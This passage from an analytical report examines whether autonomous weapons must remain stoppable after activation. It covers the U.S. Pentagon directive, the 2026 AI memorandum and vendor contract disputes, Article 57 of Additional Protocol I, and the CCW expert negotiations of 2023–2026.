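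The directive's central standard is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, and it treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

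Suppose the Navy wants a munition that searches an empty stretch of sea for one class of warship. It cannot receive commands, and it disables itself after flying for 30 minutes. The commander exercises judgement by choosing the area, the target profile, the duration and the moment of launch. Because nobody can supervise the munition, it needs both senior reviews, but the directive does not require the reviewers to reject it. They must verify that people can exercise appropriate judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", and planning ends before launch. A strict reviewer might object that operators need a way to deactivate the munition in flight, while a more lenient one could accept a switch on the launcher.

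Lawfare says that the directive does not ban weapons like this, although many people, even inside the Pentagon, have assumed that it does. Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and had earlier written the CNAS primer with Scharre.

### Is the flexibility justified?

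According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose because the right level of human judgement varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. The cases examined so far partly support this. A duty to keep every weapon reachable would rule out the 30-minute munition over empty sea, which may endanger only the crew of an enemy warship, but would allow a Patriot in automatic mode whose poorly trained operator believes whatever the screen displays. Horowitz adds that the current version was drafted to adapt to new technology, and a fixed rule about links or reaction times might become outdated.

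The reviewing officials decide what "appropriate" means, and outsiders cannot see their decisions. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular system (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever turned down a weapon because its operators could not stop it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the government to make the reviews transparent, limit the use of waivers and work for a treaty. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal.

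Secrecy matters more for this kind of rule than for a fixed one. If the directive required weapons to respond to a stop command within ten seconds, an inspector could test any weapon against that limit. Because the directive lets planning and testing substitute for intervention, its effectiveness depends on how well they are done. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational tests by two-thirds.

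The military also plans to move quickly to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should reach initial operating capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary in June 2026 about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. He credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, have geographical limits and allow for termination (Gallego, 2026). He also asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

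The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in the same month. Its draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement but specifies what systems must have:

- supervision by human operators;
- methods for intervention or termination;
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

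The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would provide evidence unavailable from the supervision experiments. Read strictly, the list would rule out the 30-minute munition, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control, but a looser reading might allow it, since a timer is also a method of termination. In the same draft, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

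### The duty to disengage or deactivate

The Pentagon's AI principles of February 2020 come closer to a general requirement that weapons can be stopped. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with these principles. Under the "governable" principle, the military must build AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

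This principle is a bigger obstacle for the munition over the empty sea than the directive's own rules are. If the munition's seeker uses AI and begins to mistake fishing boats for warships, it should be possible to switch the munition off. The principle doesn't specify whether a person must do this or an automatic mechanism is enough, and it sets no time limit. "Deployed systems" could mean the munition in the air or the rest of the stock, which the Navy could withdraw after the first bad report. The principle doesn't cover weapons with older seekers that don't use AI.

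The principle also applies only when the system behaves in an unintended way. In the earlier ceasefire example, the munition works as its designers and commander intended, but the commander's reasons have changed. A duty to be able to stop malfunctioning weapons does not cover this case.

In 2023 the United States proposed a similar idea to other governments in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments. Under the version endorsed that November, states should have appropriate safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways. Disengaging or deactivating the system is only an example of a response, so a state could choose another safeguard, such as a narrow target profile or a short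 timer, and still honour the declaration. The 2020 principle, by contrast, makes the ability to disengage or deactivate part of the design.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires the military's AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum. This requirement is broader than the 2020 principle because it is not limited to unintended behaviour, so it could cover a ceasefire. But "as needed" does not specify when the action must be taken, and officials could argue that withdrawing a weapon after a bad mission is corrective action.

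### Anthropic's refusal

The same memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links the memorandum to a dispute from earlier in the year.

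In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely saw this provision as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

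Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the AI models of the time were not reliable enough to run weapons with no human involvement, but he did not rule out such weapons for the future. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

The Pentagon has a strong argument against letting a company switch off a model in the middle of an operation. The company would be one more party able to interrupt a weapon after activation, without the commander's knowledge of the situation or responsibility for the outcome, and an enemy might find a way to use the switch. But Anthropic's safeguards limited what the military could use the model for, and a buyer can accept such limits without giving the seller a remote switch. The memorandum treats both the limits and the switch as threats to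 availability.

Neither the law nor the directive clearly rules out autonomous weapons that nobody can stop. A company that accepts a demand for "any lawful use" of its model therefore accepts that the model may direct such a weapon once the reviewers have approved the weapon or the deputy secretary has waived the review.

The parties also lacked a shared definition. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous". A ship's defensive gun supervised by a sailor fits the term if it means any weapon that selects its own targets, but not if it means only weapons that nobody supervises. General-purpose models also make the term harder to define, because they may propose targets without being part of a weapon. Under the directive, a drone counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its target, even when software suggested the target and the operator agreed within seconds. CSIS's *Defining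 Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### What OpenAI's contract depends on

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. As reported, it bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently in cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic had asked for a limit that would hold whatever the Pentagon's policy was. OpenAI's clause takes its content from that policy, so its effect depends on what the directive requires for each kind of weapon:

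- For a gun that defends a crewed ship under the exemption from senior review, the directive requires an operator who can stop it. The clause would keep an OpenAI model from running the gun without one.
- For a drone that the Pentagon fields as semi-autonomous, an operator must select the target or group of targets. The clause would keep the model from making that choice.
- For an autonomous munition that has passed both reviews although nobody can stop it, the directive requires appropriate human judgement but no power to intervene. The clause would probably not apply.

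OpenAI could reply that appropriate human judgement is a form of human control, so policy requires human control in every case. The clause would then always apply, but a commander's judgement before launch might satisfy it. Either way, the contract gives a second party a reason to insist on the directive's requirements, but it does not add to them.

The order to rewrite the directive made it important which version of the policy the clause refers to. If "policy" means the policy in force when the military uses the model, the Pentagon could relax the contract by relaxing its own directive. OpenAI has said that the agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive would not loosen it. But the contract would then remain tied to the 2023 text, which does not require that a person be able to intervene in the operation of every weapon.

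Another of OpenAI's conditions may have more effect in practice. The company has said it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, not for installation on devices such as drones. A munition that relied on a cloud model to pick its targets would need a working link, and an enemy who jammed that link would cut the munition off from both the model and the operator. The condition would still allow a cloud model to assign targets to many drones while their links work.

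If Congress enacted the Senate committee's list, the law would require the Pentagon to provide supervision and a means of intervention or termination, regardless of which company supplied the model or what its contract said.

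## The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The American directive allows officials to approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop after activation, but the law of armed conflict may be stricter. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about what this duty requires of a commander whose weapon chooses its own targets.

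### What Article 57 requires

Paragraph 1 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Paragraph 2(a) covers the time before an attack. Those who plan or decide on it must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and do not have special protection, as hospitals do;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians;
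- refrain from launching the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Under paragraph 2(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Paragraph 2(a) is addressed to planners and decision-makers, but paragraph 2(b) does not specify who must act, so it also applies to the pilot or gunner who carries out the attack.

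The law tolerates some expected harm to civilians, so an attack does not have to be cancelled or suspended whenever civilians appear. The duty is also easier to meet for some targets than for others. A civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they are using it, so a reason to cancel may arise when they get out. A tank, by contrast, remains a military objective wherever it goes. This is one reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The usual reason to cancel an attack on such targets will be the presence of civilians nearby.

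More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not. The makers of the Patriot, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are therefore all based in countries that are not parties.

Customary law fills much of this gap. Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law states the duty as an obligation to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The study is influential but is not law, and the United States has criticized its methods. Still, the United States and Israel accept that they must take feasible precautions, so they can more easily dispute what is feasible than deny the duty altogether. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

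### Whether the weapon must be one that people can stop

On a narrow reading, paragraph 2(b) requires people to use only whatever means they have of stopping an attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the paragraph binds only those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend an attack. On this reading, someone who has activated a weapon without a communications link cannot cancel or suspend its attack, and so does not breach the paragraph by letting it continue.

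The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers some support for this reading. It bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts those with fewer than ten if, among other conditions, each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Nobody can recall such a submunition, and the states that agreed on the exception accepted automatic limits. But these submunitions search a small area for a short time, so they are a weak precedent for a drone that searches for hours.

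Some legal scholars argue that the rules on precautions do not require human judgement in selecting and engaging targets. If they are right, software that recognizes civilians and breaks off the attack could fulfil the duty by itself.

The broader reading is based on the fact that the duty continues after launch. In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions on their own, because if they were, there would be no continuing obligation to cancel. On this legal basis, the ICRC demands that users be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time.

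Under the narrow reading, a commander could also escape the duty by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible to fulfil. In response, the ICRC cites the rule on choosing weapons in paragraph 2(a) and argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an autonomous weapon engages too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the commander to use a slower or remotely controlled weapon instead, provided it would suffice.

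The ICRC accepts self-destruction or self-neutralization as a fallback, so it does not conclude that every weapon without a stop command is unlawful. But a timer cannot meet the requirement in paragraph 2(b), because it runs out at the same moment whether or not civilians have arrived.

The argument from the choice of weapons is the ICRC's best, since it relies on the treaty's words and does not require reading an unstated design standard into paragraph 2(b). Under this argument, a commander must prefer a weapon that people can stop when it is available, would reduce the expected civilian harm and is practical to use. The dispute is then about feasibility. A navy can plausibly say that regular contact would reveal its underwater vehicle, but it is much harder to justify leaving a stop command out of a drone that already carries a radio and flies where the enemy has no jammers.

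### Why armies may fire shells they cannot recall

Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell once they have fired it, but no state regards shells as unlawful for that reason. The legality of an attack depends on what the people responsible could reasonably expect when they decided on it, and for a shell those expectations stay valid until impact.

A shell travelling at an average of 300 metres per second takes about 67 seconds to reach a target 20 km away. In that time a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 93 metres. The gunner therefore has to know about pedestrians in the area the explosion will affect and within about 93 metres of it. In two hours the same person could walk 10 km, so a commander who activates a weapon for that long has to predict where people up to 10 km away will be. People in cars could come from much farther.

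Some missiles fly for an hour or more and cannot be redirected in flight, which weakens any argument based on time alone. But planners choose the targets of these missiles beforehand, usually fixed ones such as a bunker or an airfield, and can study their surroundings. The commander of an autonomous weapon faces a long delay and also does not know the target in advance.

The duty to suspend also applies between shots. If a school bus appears after an artillery battery has fired five of thirty planned shells, the battery cannot recall those five but can still withhold the other twenty-five. An autonomous weapon carrying several missiles is more like the battery than a single shell, because it still has most of its missiles after the first engagement. The accepted use of shells that cannot be recalled is therefore a better precedent for a munition that dives once onto its target than for a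 drone that can keep firing.

The duty applies again to each new strike, as a case from 1999 shows. A NATO aircrew was guiding a bomb by video onto a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train came onto the bridge. By NATO's account, it was too late for the crew to steer the bomb away. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in the second strike.

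### To whom a change must be apparent

If a drone sends no reports, its commander may never learn that a village market has opened beside the target. On a literal reading, the duty to cancel then never arises, because the change has not become apparent to anyone. That reading would give armies a reason to use weapons that send back less information.

Other parts of the law reduce this incentive. The ICRC holds that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and must keep collecting it during the attack as far as feasible. A drone that sends no reports does not excuse a commander who could have asked a forward observer, looked at the feed from a second aircraft or answered a call from an aid agency. If no other source exists, the question becomes whether it was acceptable to launch a weapon that reports nothing into a place nobody else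 could watch.

The information also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Suppose an observer sees the market but has no radio contact with the drone's operator. Under the British declaration, neither has breached paragraph 2(b), because the observer cannot stop the drone and the change is not apparent to the operator, who can. Any fault lies with whoever organized the operation without giving them a way to communicate.

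The case is harder if a drone's own sensors detect the people at the market. Anyone who thinks software may carry out the duty could argue that the change was apparent to the system and that it should have held fire. The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may help them with technical tasks. On either view, a weapon that can recognize civilians but neither holds fire nor warns anyone would be difficult to defend, and its stored data might later prove what it had detected.

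### One attack or several

Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), an article on autonomous weapons and the law, links the phrase "conduct of hostilities" to attacks in this sense. It is unclear how the definition applies to a drone that circles for an hour, fires, circles again and fires three more times.

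If the whole mission is a single attack, the duty to cancel lasts from activation until the drone lands. But commanders can then add up the military advantage of all four strikes. A strike that kills six civilians to destroy an empty truck looks excessive alone, but may look acceptable if the other three strikes destroyed the enemy's main radars. Moyes warned in 2016 about stretching the word "attack" in this way.

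Alternatively, each strike could be a separate attack that starts only when the drone selects a target. This fits the word "violence", since a circling drone has not yet hurt anyone. But the duty to cancel would then last only a few seconds at a time, and it would be difficult to say who decided on the third attack. Between strikes, only the duty of constant care would apply. That duty covers military operations generally, and according to a post about machine autonomy on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2018), the law also covers functions of a weapon other than selecting and attacking targets. However, the duty of constant care does not explicitly require anyone to stop anything.

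The ICRC combines the stricter part of each view. It counts every selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, so each must be lawful, but it treats them all as beginning at activation. The duty to cancel therefore covers every strike that has not yet happened. The ICRC cites the 1996 protocol on mines in support, because it applies several rules for attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. An odd consequence of this position is that an attack begins against a target that nobody has found and that may not exist. But the position avoids a period in which a weapon is ready to kill and no attack is legally under way.

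About ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, and the American law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several loitering munitions sent against the radars of one air defence system. But the attack as a whole has to be a finite event. If a drone patrolled a province for a day and hit whatever matched its target profile, its strikes would not qualify as a single attack, and its users would have to justify each one separately.

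### Control over the weapon and control over its effects

The law already bans weapons whose users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Most of the ICRC's legal argument is about limiting effects. To keep a weapon's effects within the law, users must be able to understand, predict and explain what it will do in the particular circumstances. The ICRC says that activating a weapon without knowing what might trigger it amounts to "blind firing".

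People can control a weapon's effects without controlling the weapon directly. Users of the 30-minute munition discussed earlier, which hunts warships over an empty stretch of sea, can predict and limit its effects even though they cannot control it after launch. Conversely, an operator may be able to switch off a swarm at any time and still be unable to predict what it will do, because its members react to one another in ways nobody can foresee. The ICRC considers such swarms, and weapons whose machine learning changes their behaviour during an attack, likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

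The ICRC treats supervision and deactivation as ways to keep a weapon's effects lawful when circumstances change, and wants a treaty to require them to the maximum extent feasible. It never says outright that direct control is unnecessary. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports one draft provision that forbids using a weapon whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit, and a separate provision that requires human judgement and control. Predictable effects would therefore not excuse a state from the second requirement.

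### A two-hour search and civilians after 40 minutes

A hypothetical drone carries four missiles. Its commander activates it for two hours over a square of farmland, 10 km on each side, to find and destroy one type of armoured air defence vehicle. One road crosses the square, and the enemy vehicles are hidden along it. Reconnaissance before launch found no civilians.

After 40 minutes, a 600-metre column of displaced families arrives on foot along the road. An observer reports them to the commander five minutes later, and the commander needs another three minutes to decide and get an order through.

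| Version of the mission | Weapon stops after | Time civilians share the area with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours, no link | 120 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Two hours, reports but accepts no commands | 120 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Two hours, accepts a stop command, but nobody reports the column | 120 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Two hours, accepts a stop command, observer reports | 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
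| Separate 30-minute missions, no link, observer reports | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One 30-minute mission, no link | 30 minutes | None |

In the fifth version, the second drone is already flying when the column arrives, and the commander can only decline to launch the third. Short missions partly substitute for a stop command because each launch requires a new decision.

Whether the commander has to stop the attack depends on the expected harm. Suppose a missile endangers anyone within 200 metres. A strike anywhere on a 1 km stretch of the 10 km road would then endanger the column, so a strike at a random point on the road has a 10% chance of doing so. If the drone fires all four missiles while the column is on the road, and the strikes fall independently, the chance that at least one endangers the families is 34%.

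If one strike in ten would land beside the column and kill 20 civilians, and the other nine would kill none, the average expected toll is two deaths per strike. A commander might call that average proportionate to the loss of an air defence vehicle that threatens many aircraft, but a strike that kills 20 may well be excessive. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, so in its view the commander must act as soon as a strike beside the column becomes a realistic possibility. Someone who assessed the search as a whole, using averages, might let it continue. The ICRC's approach is better suited to a weapon that can still be told where not to fire, because the commander can rule out strikes beside the column and still allow the others.

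Paragraph 2(b) permits suspension as well as cancellation, but suspending the search would help little here, because the families need two and a half hours to cross the square at 4 km/h and the search has 80 minutes left. Changing the parameters would preserve more of the mission. The commander could exclude the stretch of road around the column, with a generous margin because the column is moving, and let the drone search the rest of the square.

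Without a link to the weapon, the legality of the attack depends almost entirely on the decision to launch. If displaced people had been using that road all week, their arrival was foreseeable, and the commander should not have activated a weapon for two hours with no way to stop it. If nobody could have expected them, the launch may have been lawful, and on the narrow reading the commander does not breach paragraph 2(b) by failing to cancel or suspend an attack that cannot be stopped. The ICRC would still ask whether a drone with a stop command was available. The duty of constant care also continues, so the commander should at least have the observer turn the families back.

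If a weapon sends reports but cannot be stopped, the commander knows more, but the legal position for the current flight hardly changes. The reports matter more for the next flight, because a commander who has watched civilians use the road can no longer call their presence unexpected. Being able to stop a weapon that sends no reports changes the legal position just as little, unless the commander gets information from another source.

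Few published exercises come close to this case. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional battles for governments to discuss and, by design, leaves the legal questions unanswered. In the most similar one, an air force wants to strike a munitions convoy on a mountain road before dawn. Scattered houses, people on foot and small commercial vehicles are in the area. The scenario gives no search time, but it includes variants in which civilian activity fluctuates unpredictably and jamming cuts the link.

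The convoy will soon enter a part of the pass where steep slopes and trees hide it from above. In one variant of the scenario, only autonomous systems can still attack it there. The same cover would also prevent anyone from seeing whether a farmer's truck had joined the road. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon could keep checking for civilians and suspend or abort the attack itself. In another scenario, set in a forest with unreliable communications, they ask whether an autonomous weapon could guard the terrain as a properly marked minefield does.

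If the weapon cannot make that check reliably, the ICRC's reasoning supports striking before the convoy reaches the hidden stretch, or choosing another method. On the narrow reading, the commander could still send the weapon in after the convoy if there was good reason at launch to expect the road to stay clear of civilians during the few minutes of the attack.

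## The Geneva negotiations on limits, parameters and deactivation, 2023 to 2026

A new treaty could settle whether armies may use weapons that nobody can stop after activation. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the 1996 rules on land mines, agreed in 2013 to hold meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts agreed on a non-treaty text in September 2026, but in November the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

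### A text "without prejudging its nature"

In November 2023 the parties asked their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its ..." (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). Delegates had to negotiate the wording without knowing whether the elements would end up in a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 parties could block the result.

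In 2019 the group had agreed, as the American delegation later recalled, that the law could require people to intervene in a weapon's operation to the extent feasible. In its 2023 report, the group recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it. In 2025 he asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the alternative was that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts selecting targets. The phrase then in the text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was vague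 enough to fit either view.

### The draft of December 2025 and its "and/or"

In the draft of 18 December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states should ensure such judgement and control through several measures. Three of them concern the period after activation:

- People responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.
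- The system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
- The weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

The draft set no maximum duration, area or number of engagements, and it used "should" for all the measures. A separate paragraph provided that states "must" take the measures into account in design, development and use, but a state can take a measure into account and still decide against it.

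The "and/or" allowed states to satisfy the third measure with a stop command, a self-acting limit, or both. A weapon that operators cannot send commands to would therefore comply if it had a timer. The drone in the earlier two-hour search would satisfy this measure by destroying itself at the end of the search, even though the displaced families had by then been on the road with it for 80 minutes.

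The words "in a timely manner" applied only to deactivation. The draft did not specify how soon a self-acting mechanism had to take effect or how often it might fail, whereas the 1996 mine protocol gives figures for both. "Self-deactivation" was an especially easy requirement to meet if the negotiators meant what that protocol means by it, because a battery running out permanently would then count. Some small electric drones might qualify without any added safeguard.

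There were good reasons not to require both mechanisms by replacing "and/or" with "and". A ship's gun with a sailor beside it needs an off switch, but nobody would want it to self-destruct. An underwater vehicle may be out of reach for hours, however it is designed. The ICRC's approach deals with both cases by accepting a self-acting mechanism only when users cannot deactivate the weapon. The December draft gave neither deactivation nor self-acting mechanisms priority, so a state could choose a timer even where a stop command was easy to provide.

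The word "significantly" also left a gap in the second measure. If a weapon may make insignificant changes on its own, somebody has to decide which changes are significant. A programmer could treat a 5% extension of the search area as minor, but ten such extensions in a row would enlarge the area by 63%.

### What the chair changed before the final week

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text dated 5 June 2026, a draft report circulated on 7 July, extra suggestions from the chair, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. As the chair cut and merged text, the measures on control moved from paragraph 38 on 1 September to paragraph 37 on 3 September and paragraph 36 on the day of adoption.

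Much of what is known about the final week comes from transcripts published by the United Nations (2026). Speech recognition software produced them, and they are not official records. "LAWS", the abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, often appears as "laws" or "loss", and for some statements the software transcribed an interpreter's words. The transcript of a proposal that a delegate read aloud may therefore differ slightly from the written version.

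The July draft had kept the phrase "human judgment and control", with an explanation that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. In the suggestions that delegates discussed on 1 September, the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". The chair also added a sentence stating that people exercise such control "directly or indirectly", as long as they determine, based on the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with the law.

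The order of the phrase matters because "human" could describe both nouns in the old version but describes only judgment in the new one. Pakistan warned that the new phrase could suggest that a machine might control itself. That reading was plausible, since Finland argued the same afternoon that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack after people no longer could. Belgium reminded the meeting that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for the many delegations that had first asked for meaningful human control.

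Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued that when the two ideas form a single concept, some readers will take it to mean ongoing human control over the system's operation. Israel held that people may exercise judgment through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. It wanted the text to name "measures implemented prior to use" among the factors to consider.

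Most of Israel's examples are measures taken before activation. Such measures might have prevented the loss of the Tornado in 2003, but they cannot account for an unforeseen ceasefire that comes later.

### "Throughout the operation of the system"

Ireland proposed a different second half for the new sentence. Its version would have accepted that control can be indirect, but required that people remain able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". This was the closest the talks came that week to a general duty to ensure that people can still intervene after a weapon is activated.

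Singapore objected that the proposal seemed to imply constant human control, which in its view contradicts the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when an operator is unlikely to have the cognitive capacity to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which people cannot call off the attack, and suggested deleting the proposal's final phrase.

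Singapore is right that people cannot intervene during a single shot, as the timing of the Phalanx showed. But such a gun may be on duty for weeks, and its operation includes quiet hours when the crew can switch it off. Whether Ireland's wording can be met depends on whether it requires that people be able to intervene at every instant or only at every stage.

Norway tried to remove this ambiguity. Its delegate read the Irish proposal to mean that whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that point. Norway's own version stated outright that constant direct control is not necessary, but people would have to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgments, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

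Norway's wording is easier to defend than Ireland's because it ties the capacity to intervene to a legal need. It would not require a sailor to be able to veto each burst from a ship's gun during a missile attack. It would be harder to reconcile with a drone that searches for two hours without a link in an area where civilians may arrive, because circumstances can change long before the drone attacks. Nobody can know in advance exactly when reassessment will become necessary, so the safest way to comply would be to keep long-running weapons reachable for most of their flight.

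Finland's deletion would have removed only a few words, but the effect would have been large. People would still have to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment, but the text would no longer specify for how long. A commander who could cancel the launch might meet that requirement, even if nobody could reach the weapon a minute later.

Norway and Pakistan objected to the chair's phrase "provided they determine". Norway thought it suggested that a determination before activation is enough, which may be true in some cases but not in all, given the duty of constant care. Pakistan feared that the determination would replace control, because a state could decide in good faith that a weapon will comply with the law and so meet its obligation, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards.

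Pakistan captured the underlying disagreement by contrasting care with capacity. A commander who acted diligently has met the standard of care even if the weapon could not be recalled, whereas capacity is an ability to act, which an inspector can test by sending the weapon a command. Lawyers disagree about Article 57 along much the same line. Ireland, Norway and Pakistan wanted both care and capacity, while Israel thought even the chair's sentence was too demanding because it might require a human determination for each specific use.

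Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole that lets machines attack without real-time supervision, but it acknowledged the practical problems and was open to compromise. Most delegations that commented, including several that wanted strong wording, accepted that control need not be direct or constant. The ICRC agreed, and its delegate said the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack.

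### Measures of control or a menu of options

The United Kingdom focused on the structure of the text. Its delegate described a chain that runs from the law to the people it addresses and then to the "measures of control" that give effect to their judgments. Some of these measures, such as orders and procedures, govern people, while others apply to the weapon or to where and how people use it. In the British view, human mechanisms are only one part of the whole, and a text that concentrates on one moment in a weapon's life would miss the rest.

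This account usefully covers controls that work without anyone operating them, such as a timer, a fence or an exclusion zone. It also explains how a weapon can be under control while its operator is asleep. But the British scheme doesn't rank the measures, so it gives no reason to prefer a stop command to a limit set in advance. It leaves that choice to the people who apply the law in each case. Japan and Canada also wanted the measures to depend on context.

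Bangladesh said that the phrases "include inter alia", "can limit" and "taking into account" in the draft risked turning essential safeguards into options, and asked for clear obligations. The ICRC also warned that the measures would become meaningless if states diluted them or presented them as optional. It argued that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It pointed out that militaries already take such measures with existing weapons, and that the draft set no limit on the size of the area or the length of the operation.

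Canada, Australia and Israel took the opposite view. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel described them as practical tools and wanted the text to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Israel said that South Korea and the United States shared its understanding, but the United States considered three measures always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It did not include stopping or neutralizing a weapon, because this is sometimes not feasible.

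The American delegation also thought the chair's draft was too weak in requiring only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. The delegate argued that being able to limit the effects does not satisfy the law, because people must limit them where the rules demand it. The ICRC accepted "can" as a minimum because it obliges states to have the means. A state could follow the American version by limiting the effects before launch, even if it kept no means of doing so later, and could follow the ICRC's reading of the draft without using the means it had.

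The chair's introductory sentence for the measures described them as neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan wanted obligations but was prepared to accept this wording if the alternative was an openly optional list. Each side could then interpret the sentence in its own way, which makes a text easier to adopt but gives a weapons designer little guidance.

### The number of engagements

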